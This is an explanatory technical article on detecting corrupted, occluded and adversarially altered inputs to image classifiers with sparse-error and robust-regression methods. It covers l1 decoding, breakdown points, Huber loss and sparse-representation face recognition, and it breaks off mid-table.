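# Detecting corrupted and adversarially altered inputs to perception models with sparse-error and robust-regression methods

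## What kinds of altered input must a perception system catch?

A perception model is a program that infers facts about the world from sensor data. The standard example is an image classifier, a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bicycle" or "stop sign". It returns a label for any array of numbers of the right size, even if there is mud on the lens, a sticker on the sign or an object absent from the training data. The label alone does not show that anything is wrong, so engineers often add a detector, a second program that examines the input and raises an alarm when the model's answer should not be trusted.

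One family of detectors, based on robust statistics and signal processing, treats each input as a normal signal plus a sparse error, meaning one that affects few of the input's values. These detectors try to recover both parts and flag the input when the error is large or the two parts together fit the input poorly. Much of their appeal is that the same calculation can detect both a speck of dirt and a deliberate attack. But many altered inputs do not satisfy the assumption that the error is sparse.

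### One equation and four cases

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, holds a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, 150,528 values in all. Put each value on a scale from 0 to 1, and write the whole list as y. The model of an altered input is then

y = x + e

Here x is the clean signal, the picture the camera would have delivered if nothing had interfered, and e is the error vector, with one entry per value. The detector receives only y. For any x and y of the same length, some e satisfies the equation, so the equation is useful only with assumptions about x and e. These assumptions differ a good deal between kinds of altered input.

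Accidental corruption is the most ordinary kind of altered input. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types of corruption, at five levels of severity, to photographs from ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset. The types include low-light camera noise, bit errors, blur from a moving or badly focused camera, snow, frost on the lens, fog, changes of brightness and JPEG compression artefacts. Their error vectors have little in common. Bit errors change scattered values by a lot and leave the rest unchanged, so e is sparse. Low-light noise and fog change nearly every value. With blur, e is the fine detail that the picture has lost, so it depends on x. In that study, the error rate on clean pictures fell from 43.5% for the older network AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50, but the extra error caused by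 corruption hardly changed.

An occlusion occurs when something stands between the camera and the scene. The error e is zero outside the obstacle. Inside it, e is the difference between the obstacle and the scene behind it, and its entries can be as large as the scale allows. The error is sparse if the obstacle leaves most of the view open, as a leaf on the lens does but a lorry filling the frame does not. Whether an object counts as an occlusion also depends on the choice of x. For example, a parked car can hide part of a shopfront, but it is the signal for a system that looks for cars.

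An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data did not represent. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes two ways this happens and gives an example of each. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a new category, such as a bicycle when the system was never trained on bicycles. In a covariate shift, the categories are familiar but other features change, as when a system trained on daytime images is used at night. We can imagine a clean x for the night image, which would be the same scene in daylight. The bicycle image may have no clean x, because the camera worked correctly and no pixel is wrong, and e is then undefined. With or without a clean original, a detector can still compute the residual, which is the part of y left over after a model of normal inputs has explained as much as it can.

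An adversarial perturbation is a change chosen to make the model err. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes adversarial examples as inputs that resemble the original but change the model's prediction. The attacker's purpose defines the category, so e can have any shape. An attacker with access to the digital file can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. Physical attacks include putting black and white stickers on a road sign and wearing printed eyeglass frames that mislead a face-recognition system. Real attackers sometimes use cruder methods. NIST reports that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation.

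These categories overlap. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) counts adversarial examples as a form of covariate shift. A useful way to separate the categories is by whether someone chooses e. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure corruption robustness as average accuracy over the corruptions a system is likely to meet, and adversarial robustness as the worst accuracy that any perturbation within a fixed limit can produce.

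The gap between average and worst-case changes can be very wide, even for a simple model. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through the case of a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is a flat plane. Suppose that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each of the 3,072 values of a small image, and that the classifier then errs 1% of the time. A typical noise vector has length 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. The clean image is only about 0.23 from the boundary, which is 0.1 times 2.33, the number of standard deviations that cuts off 1% of a bell curve. An attacker who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error with a change more than 20 times shorter than the typical noise vector. A detector that looked only at the length of e would flag the noise, which is usually harmless, before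 it flagged the attack. Ford and colleagues also measured neural networks, whose boundaries are not flat, and found that most test images lay close to the linear prediction.

### Four ways to measure an error

Length is one of four common measures of an error vector. The l0 size is the number of nonzero entries, and it ignores how large they are. The l1 size is the sum of their absolute values. The l2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The l-infinity size is the largest absolute value among the entries, and it ignores how many others there are. Take three changes to the 224 by 224 image:

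| Change | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifts by 8/255 | 150,528 | about 4,722 | about 12.2 | 0.03 |
| A round patch 80 pixels across, each value in it shifts by 0.5 | about 15,080 | about 7,540 | about 61.4 | 0.5 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 3 | 3 | about 1.7 | 1 |

A shift of 8/255 is eight steps on the 256-step scale in which image files usually store brightness, and a viewer may well miss it. The patch covers about 10% of the pixels and is obvious. The faint change is ten times larger than the patch in l0 size but sixteen times smaller in l-infinity size. Calling a perturbation "small" therefore means little without naming the measure, and a method guaranteed to withstand small errors in one measure may have no guarantee in another.

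### Structure as evidence

Sparse-error detection relies on the structure of normal inputs and treats whatever does not fit that structure as evidence of an alteration. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, and a sum of relatively few smooth waves reproduces most of the picture, which is why JPEG compression works. A lone white pixel in a dark sky does not fit, because reproducing it takes a great many waves. *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) formalises this contrast by assuming that x needs few waves and that e changes few pixels. It splits y into a part of each kind plus a small remainder, because no real photograph is exactly a sum of a few waves. Other methods replace the waves with a dictionary, a matrix whose columns are building blocks such as training images, or with a neural network that has learned what normal inputs look like. In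 each case the detector looks for a simple signal and a sparse error that together account for y, often by l1 decoding, which minimises the sum of absolute residuals.

The argument depends on both halves of the assumption. If x has no structure, there is no way to tell that a value is wrong. If e can change every value, part of it can look like signal, and Bafna and colleagues note that no algorithm can guarantee a good recovery of x when only the l-infinity size of e is limited. Their model still covers stickers on signs, adversarial eyeglasses, physical obstructions and material spliced into an audio or video file, because these attacks all leave most of the values unchanged.

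### Detecting, locating and correcting

A system can detect, locate or correct an alteration to its input. Detection determines whether something is wrong with the input. Location finds the support of e, the positions where it is nonzero, which for images is usually given as an occlusion map that marks the suspect pixels. Correction estimates x, which the perception model can then process as usual. Recovering e exactly achieves all three, since its nonzero entries show that the input was altered and where, and y − e is the clean signal. With partial knowledge, a system may manage some of these tasks but not others. For example, a detector may conclude that a picture is blurred because it lacks fine detail, but have no region to point to, and a system with a perfect occlusion map may still not know what the obstacle hides.

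Detection alone is useful when a person can take over, provided the warning comes early enough for them to act. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras and includes a "degradation detection system" that should notice poor visibility and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is examining whether it does so in glare, dust and similar conditions. According to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), the agency had reports of nine incidents, one of them fatal, that may be tied to failures of this system, and was concerned that alerts came only immediately before a crash. Tesla's analysis suggested that an updated detector might have affected three of the incidents. NHTSA has not yet established a defect, and in July 2026 it was still asking Tesla for data in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01*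 (2026).

Against an attacker, detecting altered inputs and correcting them are closer in difficulty than they may seem. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector robust to every perturbation up to some size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to every perturbation up to ε/2. Given a suspect input y, the classifier searches all points within ε/2 of y for one that the detector accepts, and returns that point's label. If y is a clean input x perturbed by at most ε/2, the search succeeds because x is one such point. Any other accepted point is also within ε/2 of y and hence within ε of x, where a robust detector accepts only points with the correct label. The search would take far too long to be practical, but the result can be used to check published claims. For 12 of the 14 detectors that Tramèr revisited, the reported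 results would imply a classifier far more robust than any then known, which is a strong reason to doubt them.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Most detectors first compute a score that should be higher for altered inputs, such as the l1 size of the recovered error or the length of the residual. An operator then picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs flagged, and the detection rate is the share of altered inputs flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. To set the false-alarm rate at 2%, one can score a large set of normal inputs and choose the threshold that 2% of them exceed. The rate will hold only while later normal inputs resemble that set.

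Researchers often summarize a detector's performance over all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC can hide what an operator most needs to know, which is how many altered inputs the detector catches at an acceptable false-alarm rate. A detector that scores 90% of altered inputs above every normal input and the other 10% below every normal input has an AUROC of 0.90. A second detector that scores every altered input just below the top tenth of normal inputs has the same AUROC. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the first catches 90% of the altered inputs and the second catches none.

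A detector needs a low false-alarm rate because it processes many inputs and few of them are altered. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If the detector judges every frame separately, a false-alarm rate of 2% means 2,160 false alarms an hour. If one frame in 10,000 is altered and the detector catches 95% of those, it will find about 10 altered frames an hour, so fewer than one alarm in 200 will be genuine. Reducing false alarms to one an hour would require a rate of about 0.001%, which a test set of 10,000 normal images is too small to verify.

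Combining frames, for example by requiring two flags in a row, reduces false alarms. If errors on successive frames were independent, this rule would cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.04%, or about 43 false alarms an hour. The real reduction is smaller because an odd reflection that causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next.

### What the attacker may know

When fog or a fallen leaf alters an image, nobody chooses the error e, so a detection rate measured on typical examples roughly predicts the rate in use. When an attacker chooses e, the rate depends on what the attacker knows about two programs, the perception model and the detector. For the perception model, NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, made with full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, made with little or none, with grey-box attacks in between. Even an attacker who can only submit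 images and read the answers can often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, or can build the attack on a substitute model and transfer it to the target.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge about the detector. A zero-knowledge adversary does not know that a detector exists and attacks the unprotected model. A limited-knowledge adversary knows the detection scheme and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge adversary also has the detector's parameters and can look for an input that fools both the model and the detector. Against a sparse-error detector, perfect knowledge would mean knowing the dictionary, the recovery procedure and the score.

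An attacker's knowledge of the classifier is separate from their knowledge of the detector, and results are easy to misread when a paper reports only one. A white-box attack on the classifier may still be a zero-knowledge attack on the detector, and a high detection rate against it shows only that the detector catches attackers who are not trying to evade it. An attack designed to fool both the model and the detector is called detector-aware or, in much of the literature, adaptive. NIST asks for tests against such attacks before anyone relies on a defence, because researchers have repeatedly published defences that worked against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones.

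## How does l1 minimisation find errors whose positions are unknown?

Suppose five instruments measure the same quantity and return 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9. The least-squares estimate is the number that minimises the sum of squared residuals, which here is the mean, 3.4. The residuals are then −1.4 for each of the first four readings and 5.6 for the last, so all five look somewhat wrong. This happens because the residuals are squared: moving the estimate from 2 to 3.4 cuts the last squared residual from 49 to about 31 and adds only about 2 to each of the others.

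Least absolute deviations, or l1 regression, minimises the sum of absolute residuals. For the readings 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9, it gives an estimate of 2, with a residual of 7 on the last reading and zero on the rest. If the estimate rises slightly above 2, four absolute residuals grow and one shrinks, each by the same amount, so the sum increases. If the estimate falls below 2, all five grow. The minimum is therefore at the median, and the nonzero residual shows which reading is bad, even though its position was not known in advance.

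The method depends on agreement among the readings. If three of the five are corrupted to 9, l1 regression returns 9 and leaves residuals of −7 on the two uncorrupted readings, so a detector that used those residuals would flag the wrong instruments.

### A decoder for many unknowns

An image needs more than one unknown number. Write the clean signal x as Af, where A is a dictionary with n columns and m rows, one row for each value of the input, and the unknown vector f holds the amount of each building block. The input is then

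y = Af + e

In the five-reading example, A is a single column of five ones and f is the number 2. We assume for now that m is larger than n, so there are more values than unknowns.

Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, studied this equation as a problem in error-correcting codes. A sender expands a message f into a longer codeword Af, and the channel damages some entries on the way. Ideally the receiver would look for the g that leaves the fewest nonzero residuals in y − Ag. That problem is NP-hard in general, and known exact methods amount to searching through the possible supports. Candes and Tao's decoder instead picks the g that minimises

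‖y − Ag‖₁ = the sum over i of |yᵢ − (Ag)ᵢ|

and takes y − Ag as its estimate of e. Adding an upper bound tᵢ for each absolute residual turns this into a linear program: minimise t₁ + … + tₘ subject to −tᵢ ≤ yᵢ − (Ag)ᵢ ≤ tᵢ for every i. At the minimum each tᵢ equals the absolute residual. Standard software solves such problems efficiently.

An equivalent method first removes the signal. It uses a matrix B that sends every vector of the form Af, and no other vector, to zero, so BA = 0. This gives By = BAf + Be = Be, and the method finds the vector d of smallest l1 size with Bd = By. For the five readings, B can subtract from each reading the one after it, which gives By = (0, 0, 0, −7). The error vectors that fit these differences all have the form (c, c, c, c, c + 7). Their l1 size is 4|c| + |c + 7|, which is smallest at c = 0, so the estimated error is (0, 0, 0, 0, 7), as before.

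### When is the answer exactly right?

No decoder can correct an unlimited number of errors. Candes and Tao illustrate this with a y that takes half its entries from Af and the other half from Af′, where f′ is a different message. This y could be either Af or Af′ with half its entries corrupted, so a decoder cannot tell which message was sent.

For many matrices the limit is lower. A lemma in *Regularization of ℓ1 Minimization for Dealing with Outliers and Noise in Statistics* (Flores and Briceño-Arias, 2013) implies that if every n rows of A are linearly independent, the sparsest explanation is certain to be the true one for up to (m − n)/2 errors. This bound allows two errors in the five readings, or errors in a quarter of the entries when m = 2n.

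Whether l1 decoding succeeds depends on the range of A, the set of all vectors Az. It corrects every error on a support T if and only if each nonzero vector in that range has less l1 mass on T than off it:

Σ |(Az)ᵢ| over i in T < Σ |(Az)ᵢ| over i not in T, whenever Az ≠ 0

*The Limits of Error Correction with lp Decoding* (Wang, Xu and Tang, 2010) bases its analysis on this condition. The proof that it is sufficient and necessary is short. Replacing the true f with f + z, for any nonzero z, changes the residual from e to e − Az. On T, this reduces the sum of absolute residuals by at most the mass of Az on T. Off T, the residuals were zero, so the sum grows by the whole mass of Az there. If the mass off T is always larger, every wrong answer has a larger total residual than f. Conversely, suppose that for some nonzero z, Az has at least as much mass on T as off it. Let e equal Az on T and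 zero elsewhere. Then f + z fits all the entries in T perfectly, and its total residual is no larger than that of f, so the decoder is not guaranteed to return f.

The range of A in the five-readings example contains only constant vectors (c, c, c, c, c). Any two entries make up two fifths of such a vector's l1 mass, which is less than half, and any three make up three fifths, so the method corrects any two errors but not every set of three. The size of the errors doesn't matter, so a bad reading of nine million would still leave the estimate at 2.

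For images, the condition favours building blocks whose mass is spread over many pixels. If one column of A is a single bright pixel, the range contains a vector with all its mass in one place, and the decoder will treat an error there as part of the signal. (An attacker who can choose an error inside the range of A leaves no residual at all, which matters when the attacker knows the detector.)

Checking the condition directly is rarely feasible. An input of 1,000 values has more than 10^139 possible supports of size 100, and each one would have to be checked against every vector in the range.

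### Restricted isometry

Candes and Tao therefore use a stronger property, restricted isometry, which concerns the matrix B. Its constant δ_S is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_S)‖d‖₂² ≤ ‖Bd‖₂² ≤ (1 + δ_S)‖d‖₂²

holds for every vector d with at most S nonzero entries. When δ_S is small, B nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector, although it sends many dense vectors to zero.

If δ_2S < 1, at most one error with S or fewer nonzero entries fits the data. The difference between two distinct such errors has at most 2S nonzero entries, so B cannot map it to zero, and the two errors give different values of By. Candes and Tao show that l1 minimisation finds the sparse error under a somewhat stronger condition, δ_S + δ_2S + δ_3S < 1.

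Random matrices have this property with overwhelming probability when S is small enough. For Gaussian matrices, whose entries are drawn independently from a bell curve, Candes and Tao's proof covers errors in about 2.3 of every 10,000 entries when m = 2n, and 3.6 of every 10,000 when m = 4n. Candes and Tao call these bounds overly pessimistic.

In their simulations, the decoder tolerated far more errors than the proof guarantees. They used a Gaussian A with 512 or 1,024 rows, placed the errors at random, drew their values from a normal distribution, and ran 100 trials at each setting. With m = 2n, the decoder recovered the message every time as long as no more than about 17% of the entries were wrong. With m = 4n and 512 rows, the limit was about 34%. The 17% figure is more than 700 times the proven one. Part of the gap comes from a loose proof, and part comes from testing random error positions,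 which are not the worst case.

Flores and Briceño-Arias object to restricted isometry on other grounds. The property is sufficient but not necessary, the only matrices known to have it for large S are random, and multiplying a matrix by an invertible one can make its isometry constants arbitrarily bad. Yet replacing B by GB, with G invertible, leaves the set of solutions to Bd = By unchanged, so l1 minimisation returns the same answer even if the constants have become useless. A dictionary of photographs, whose columns resemble one another, may therefore fail a restricted-isometry test and still work well. For this reason, dense error correction for faces, covered in the next section, relies on a different analysis.

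### Every error pattern, or most of them

Wang and colleagues show that, for Gaussian A and m a large enough multiple of n, l1 decoding can correct errors in up to 23.9% of the entries even if an adversary chooses their positions. For any fixed z, the entries of Az behave like draws from a normal distribution, and the worst support T contains those with the largest absolute values. After scaling to unit variance, the draws with absolute value above t hold a share e^(−t²/2) of the total absolute value. This share reaches one half, the limit set by the recovery condition, at t = √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18, and 23.9% of draws have an absolute value above that. An adversary who controls a larger fraction can place errors where the entries of some Az are largest in absolute value, giving a wrong answer an l1 residual no larger than the true one's.

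If the errors have a fixed support and fixed signs that do not depend on A, the limit in the same setting rises to 100%, meaning that l1 decoding can tolerate any fraction of errors below 1 if m is large enough compared with n. The limit is higher because of the signs. When the decoder moves to a wrong answer, the residual on T shrinks at entries where Az has the same sign as e and grows where the signs differ. If A is random, about half the entries on T shrink and half grow, so these changes nearly cancel and the growth off T makes the total residual larger.

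The same effect appears in the five readings if two are too high and two are too low, as in 2, 9, 9, −5, −5. The median is still 2 and the residuals identify all four errors, even though three errors of +7 were enough to make the method fail.

A claim that l1 decoding "corrects 34% of errors" should specify which errors. Scattered bit errors may be close to the random case, but a dark glove in front of a bright wall is not, because the errors it causes are nearly all negative and grouped together. An attacker can search directly for the worst pattern. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (2019) considers a case between random and worst-case errors, allowing corruptions of any value but assuming that they are independent of the rows of A. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty sensor but not for an attacker who has a copy of the dictionary.

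Wang and colleagues also consider replacing the l1 penalty with the sum of |yᵢ − (Ag)ᵢ|^p for p between 0 and 1. As p falls from 1 towards 0, the fraction of errors that can be corrected in every pattern rises from 23.9% towards 50%. But for p below 1 the problem is not convex, so an algorithm may stop at a local minimum. The worst-case limit for errors with fixed support and signs is also lower than for l1, at two thirds. Karmalkar and Price (2018), in *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression*, leave open whether any algorithm with a practical running time can correct every pattern up to 50%.

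Karmalkar and Price also consider dictionaries with more columns than the input has values, a case that matters for images. The range of A can then contain every possible y, so l1 regression alone would fit any corruption perfectly. To separate the signal from the error, they also limit the l1 norm of g, which favours explanations that use few building blocks. With a Gaussian A and a signal made of k blocks, the method needs a number of measurements proportional to k log(n/k) and tolerates the same 23.9% of corrupted entries.

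### Huber's loss as a model of sparse errors

So far every entry has been either exactly right or arbitrarily wrong. Real measurements also carry small noise everywhere. She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, write y = Af + e + z, where z is small random noise and e is nonzero only at outliers. One way to fit this model is to minimise, over f and e together,

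½‖y − Af − e‖₂² + λ‖e‖₁

where λ sets the price of declaring an error. Hold f fixed and let r be the residual yᵢ − (Af)ᵢ at one entry. The best eᵢ minimises ½(r − eᵢ)² + λ|eᵢ|. If |r| is at most λ, the best choice is eᵢ = 0, because any reduction in the squared term costs more than it saves. If r is larger than λ, setting the derivative to zero gives eᵢ = r − λ, and if r is below −λ it gives eᵢ = r + λ. This operation is called soft thresholding: it sets small residuals to zero and pulls large ones towards zero by λ.

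Putting the best eᵢ back into the formula leaves a cost that depends on r alone:

- r²/2 when |r| ≤ λ
- λ|r| − λ²/2 when |r| > λ

This is the loss function that Peter Huber proposed in 1964. It penalises small residuals as least squares does and large ones as l1 regression does. Huber's robust regression and the sparse-error model therefore give the same estimate of f, but the sparse-error model also estimates e. Each nonzero eᵢ flags an outlier, and eᵢ is nonzero exactly when the size of the residual exceeds λ.

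For the five readings, the estimate is 2 + λ/4 when λ is at most 5.6. With λ = 1, the estimate is 2.25 and the estimated error on the last reading is 5.75. As λ approaches zero, the estimate approaches the l1 answer of 2. When λ is 5.6 or more, the method flags no errors and the estimate is the mean of all five readings.

The algorithm of She and Owen alternates between fitting f to y − e by least squares and soft-thresholding the residuals to update e. Starting from e = 0 with λ = 1, the first fit is 3.4, and the residuals of all five readings exceed the threshold in size. The second fit is 2.8, which brings the residuals of the four good readings below the threshold, so their entries in e become zero. Later fits approach 2.25. The starting point is not crucial because the combined objective is convex.

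Choosing λ is like choosing a detector's threshold, except that λ applies to individual entries. If the noise has known standard deviation σ, a classical rule sets λ = σ√(2 ln m), which is about 4.9σ for an image with 150,528 values. Because a fit follows some entries more closely than others, She and Owen adjust the rule for each entry.

### Breakdown point and leverage

Statisticians measure an estimator's robustness by its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted entries that can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. For five readings, the breakdown point is 1/5 for the mean, because one corrupted reading can shift it by any amount, and 3/5 for the median.

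When the matrix A is fixed and only y can be wrong, the breakdown point of l1 regression follows from the recovery condition. *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models* (Mizera and Müller, 1999) proves that it is M/m, where M is the smallest number of entries that can hold at least half the l1 norm of some nonzero vector in the range of A. l1 regression therefore recovers exactly from any pattern of up to M − 1 errors, but an adversary who chooses M errors can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

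The value depends heavily on A. For a single constant it is about one half. For a straight line with an unknown intercept and slope it is at most about one quarter, and evenly spaced measurements reach that bound. When the positions t run from 0 to 1, the range of A contains the line t − ¼, which has half of its l1 mass in the last quarter of the positions. Errors in that quarter can therefore tilt the fitted line even though the other three quarters of the points are correct.

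A more common definition of the breakdown point lets an adversary replace a reading together with its row of A. Under that definition, l1 regression is no more robust than least squares, because one corrupted row can ruin the fit. Suppose we fit y = ft to five points, where the true f is 2 and the first four points are (1, 2). The fifth has a corrupted t of 100 and a reading of 0. The sum of absolute residuals is 200 at f = 2 and 8 at f = 0, its minimum. l1 regression therefore returns f = 0, which fits the corrupted point exactly and leaves a residual of 2 at each of the other four.

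A row that gives its own reading this much influence over the fit has high leverage. The leverage of entry i is the i-th diagonal element of A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, which is the weight of yᵢ in its own least-squares fitted value. For the fifth point here, it is above 0.999. High leverage alone does not indicate an error. *Measurement Errors as Bad Leverage Points* (2018) distinguishes good leverage points, which lie far from the other points but close to the trend implied by the majority, from bad ones, which lie far from both.

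In a sparse-error detector, each row of A holds the values of one pixel across all the reference images or other building blocks. Someone who submits an altered picture changes y but not A, so the weakness to corrupted rows matters mainly if an attacker can tamper with the reference data. Rows can have unequal leverage even when the reference data are trusted, for instance where only one building block is bright at a pixel, but the recovery condition already accounts for this.

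She and Owen show that leverage can badly mislead l1-penalised outlier detection. In a standard artificial dataset of 75 observations, the first ten are outliers, each shifted by 10, and the next four are good leverage points. The l1-penalised method flagged the four good points (swamping), with estimated errors between −7.6 and −9.7, and missed all ten outliers (masking). The method could not identify the right outliers without swamping at any value of λ.

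Hard thresholding, which keeps large residuals at full size instead of shrinking them as soft thresholding does, identified exactly the ten outliers. But it makes the problem nonconvex, so She and Owen generally begin with a separate robust regression to get a good starting point. Karmalkar and Price note that the classical estimators with a breakdown point of one half take time exponential in the number of unknowns.

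Statisticians are still extending robust regression to cases where A may also contain errors. Least trimmed squares fits only the part of the data with the smallest residuals, typically three quarters of it. *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026) adapts this method to data in which individual entries of A may be wrong, and gives what it describes as the first breakdown result for a regression method of that kind.

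### What noise in every entry changes

Exact recovery requires the uncorrupted entries to be exactly right. If the five readings are instead 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 9.0, l1 regression returns 2.1, which is a good estimate, but four of the five residuals are now nonzero, and only their size distinguishes the error of 6.9 from noise of 0.2 or less. *LAD Regression and Nonparametric Methods for Detecting Outliers and Leverage Points* notes that, in general, an l1 fit passes exactly through at least as many points as it has coefficients. When the readings are noisy, the zero residuals result from this property of the fit, so a detector can no longer use them to identify the support of e.

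Candès and Randall (2006), in *Highly Robust Error Correction by Convex Programming*, ask how accurate the decoder can still be. They give the noise its own term w and minimise

‖y − Ag − w‖₁ subject to ‖w‖₂ ≤ ε and Aᵀw = 0

The limit ε reflects the expected length of the noise. The second constraint keeps w at right angles to the range of A, because noise inside the range can't be distinguished from signal. A variant limits the largest entry of w instead of its length, which makes the problem a linear program again.

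The ideal estimate is the least-squares estimate that one would obtain if no gross errors had occurred. If A has orthonormal columns with suitable isometry constants and the gross errors are sparse enough, the decoder's error is at most the ideal estimate's error plus a constant times ε/√(1 − n/m), however large the gross errors are. When the noise is zero, the recovery is exact, as in Candes and Tao's result. In simulations with m = 2n and 15% of the entries grossly wrong, the decoder's mean squared error was nearly always less than three times that of the ideal estimate.

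Plain l1 regression also tolerates noise, but less well. Flores and Briceño-Arias compare it with the least-squares fit to the same data without gross errors. The l1 distance between the two fitted signals is at most 2‖b‖₁/(2c − 1), where b is the part of the noise outside the range of A, and c is the smallest share of its l1 norm that any nonzero vector in that range has outside a set of k entries. For the five readings, c is 4/5 with one gross error and 3/5 with two, so the second error triples the bound. Noise can therefore do more damage as the number of gross errors nears the breakdown point. Karmalkar and Price report that even without gross errors, l1 regression needs about 56% more measurements than least squares to reach the same accuracy under Gaussian noise.

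Allowing for noise also sets a minimum size for the errors a detector can flag. In the Huber form, any entry whose residual is at most λ in absolute value gets an estimated error of zero, however many such entries there are.

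## How are covered or corrupted parts of a face image found?

In face recognition, the natural choice for the dictionary A in the equation y = Af + e is a set of photographs of the people the system is meant to recognise. A new picture of one of them should be close to a mixture of that person's pictures on file, so a scarf or a pair of sunglasses appears in e. Wright, Yang and colleagues published an early version of this idea in *Recognition via Sparse Representation* (2007) and the best-known version, sparse-representation classification (SRC), in *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation* (2009).

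### From photographs to an occlusion map

A mixture of photographs can approximate a new one because light from different sources adds together. If a camera's values are proportional to the light it receives, a picture of a face lit by two lamps is the sum of the pictures taken with each lamp alone. More generally, aligned pictures of a convex, matte object under changing light lie close to a space of only a few dimensions. Wright, Ganesh and colleagues (2011) checked this in *Sparsity and Robustness in Face Recognition*, using Extended Yale B, a database of 38 people photographed under many lighting conditions. After they removed cast shadows and shiny highlights as sparse errors, only about nine dimensions per person were significant.

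SRC has four steps:

1. Turn each aligned training photograph into a column of pixel values, scale it to length 1, and group the columns by person, so that A = [A₁ | A₂ | … | A_K] for K people.
2. Given a new aligned picture y, find the f and e that minimise ‖f‖₁ + ‖e‖₁ subject to Af + e = y.
3. Arrange e as an image. Its nonzero entries are the occlusion map, and y − e is the repaired face.
4. For each person i, keep only the coefficients fᵢ that belong to that person's photographs, and compute ‖y − e − Aᵢfᵢ‖₂. Name the person for whom this residual is smallest.

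Step 2 penalizes f because a database may hold more photographs than a picture has pixels. Without the penalty, l1 regression could then fit almost any input, including the scarf.

In a small example, two people have one photograph each, and each photograph has 20 pixels. The first person's pixels alternate between 0.3 and 0.1, and the second's between 0.1 and 0.3, so both columns have length 1. The input is the first person's photograph with the last four pixels blacked out. Explaining it as the first person plus an error gives an objective of 1.8, with 1 from the coefficient and 0.8 from the four missing values. Treating the whole picture as error gives 3.2, and using the second person plus an error gives 5. The first explanation is the minimum, with f = (1, 0) and an error on exactly the four black pixels. The residual in step 4 is then 0 for the first person and 1 for the second.

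Af + e equals y exactly for any input, so the total residual is always zero. The residual for one person is the length of the combined contribution from everyone else's photographs. A detector must therefore use the size of e or the distribution of the coefficients in f to flag an input.

### Rejecting strangers

A picture of someone who is not in the database is an out-of-distribution input, and SRC came with an early test for it. For an enrolled person, most of the weight in f should fall on that person's photographs. A stranger resembles nobody in particular, so the weight spreads out. Wright and colleagues measure this with the sparsity concentration index:

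SCI(f) = (K × s − 1) / (K − 1), where s is the largest value of ‖fᵢ‖₁ / ‖f‖₁ over all people i

The index is 1 when all the weight is on one person's photographs and 0 when it is divided equally among everyone. The system rejects an input whose index is below a threshold.

Suppose the database has four people with two photographs each. The coefficient vector (0.6, 0.3 | 0, 0.05 | 0.03, 0 | 0, −0.02) has absolute values that sum to 1, and the first person's coefficients account for 0.9 of that. The index is (4 × 0.9 − 1)/3, or about 0.87. In the vector (0.2, 0.1 | 0.15, −0.1 | 0, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.1), the largest share for any one person is 0.3, which gives an index of about 0.07. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the first input and reject the second. It would also reject a sparse vector whose only two nonzero entries are equal in size but belong to different people, because the index is 0.33.

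Wright and colleagues took an irrelevant picture found through Google, reduced it to 12 by 10 pixels and coded it with 1,207 training faces from Extended Yale B. The coefficients spread across the whole training set. For a test face of the same size, the two largest coefficients were both for training images of the right person, and SRC correctly identified 92.1% of test faces at that size.

*Recognition Via High-dimensional Data Classification* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2011), a patent application for the method, extends the test to covered faces. In its example of a valid and an invalid picture, each 30% occluded, the valid one has much sparser coefficients. In plots of detection rate against false-alarm rate, the sparse method has the highest curve of several outlier-rejection methods with 0%, 10%, 30% and 50% of the picture occluded.

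The index doesn't measure how much of the picture the photographs explain. If a hand covers nearly the whole lens, f might contain only one tiny coefficient while e accounts for the rest of the picture, and the index would still be 1. Detecting covered cameras as well as strangers would therefore require a second threshold, on the size of e. The rule was also designed for faces and does less well on general problems of recognising unfamiliar categories.

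### How much of a face can be missing?

For a test of occlusion, Wright, Ganesh and colleagues trained SRC on Extended Yale B pictures from the two mildest groups of lighting conditions and tested it on the third. They either corrupted pixels at random or covered a block of the face. The percentages of people named correctly were:

| Pixels altered | Random corruption | Block occlusion |
|---|---|---|
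| 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 100 | 99.8 |
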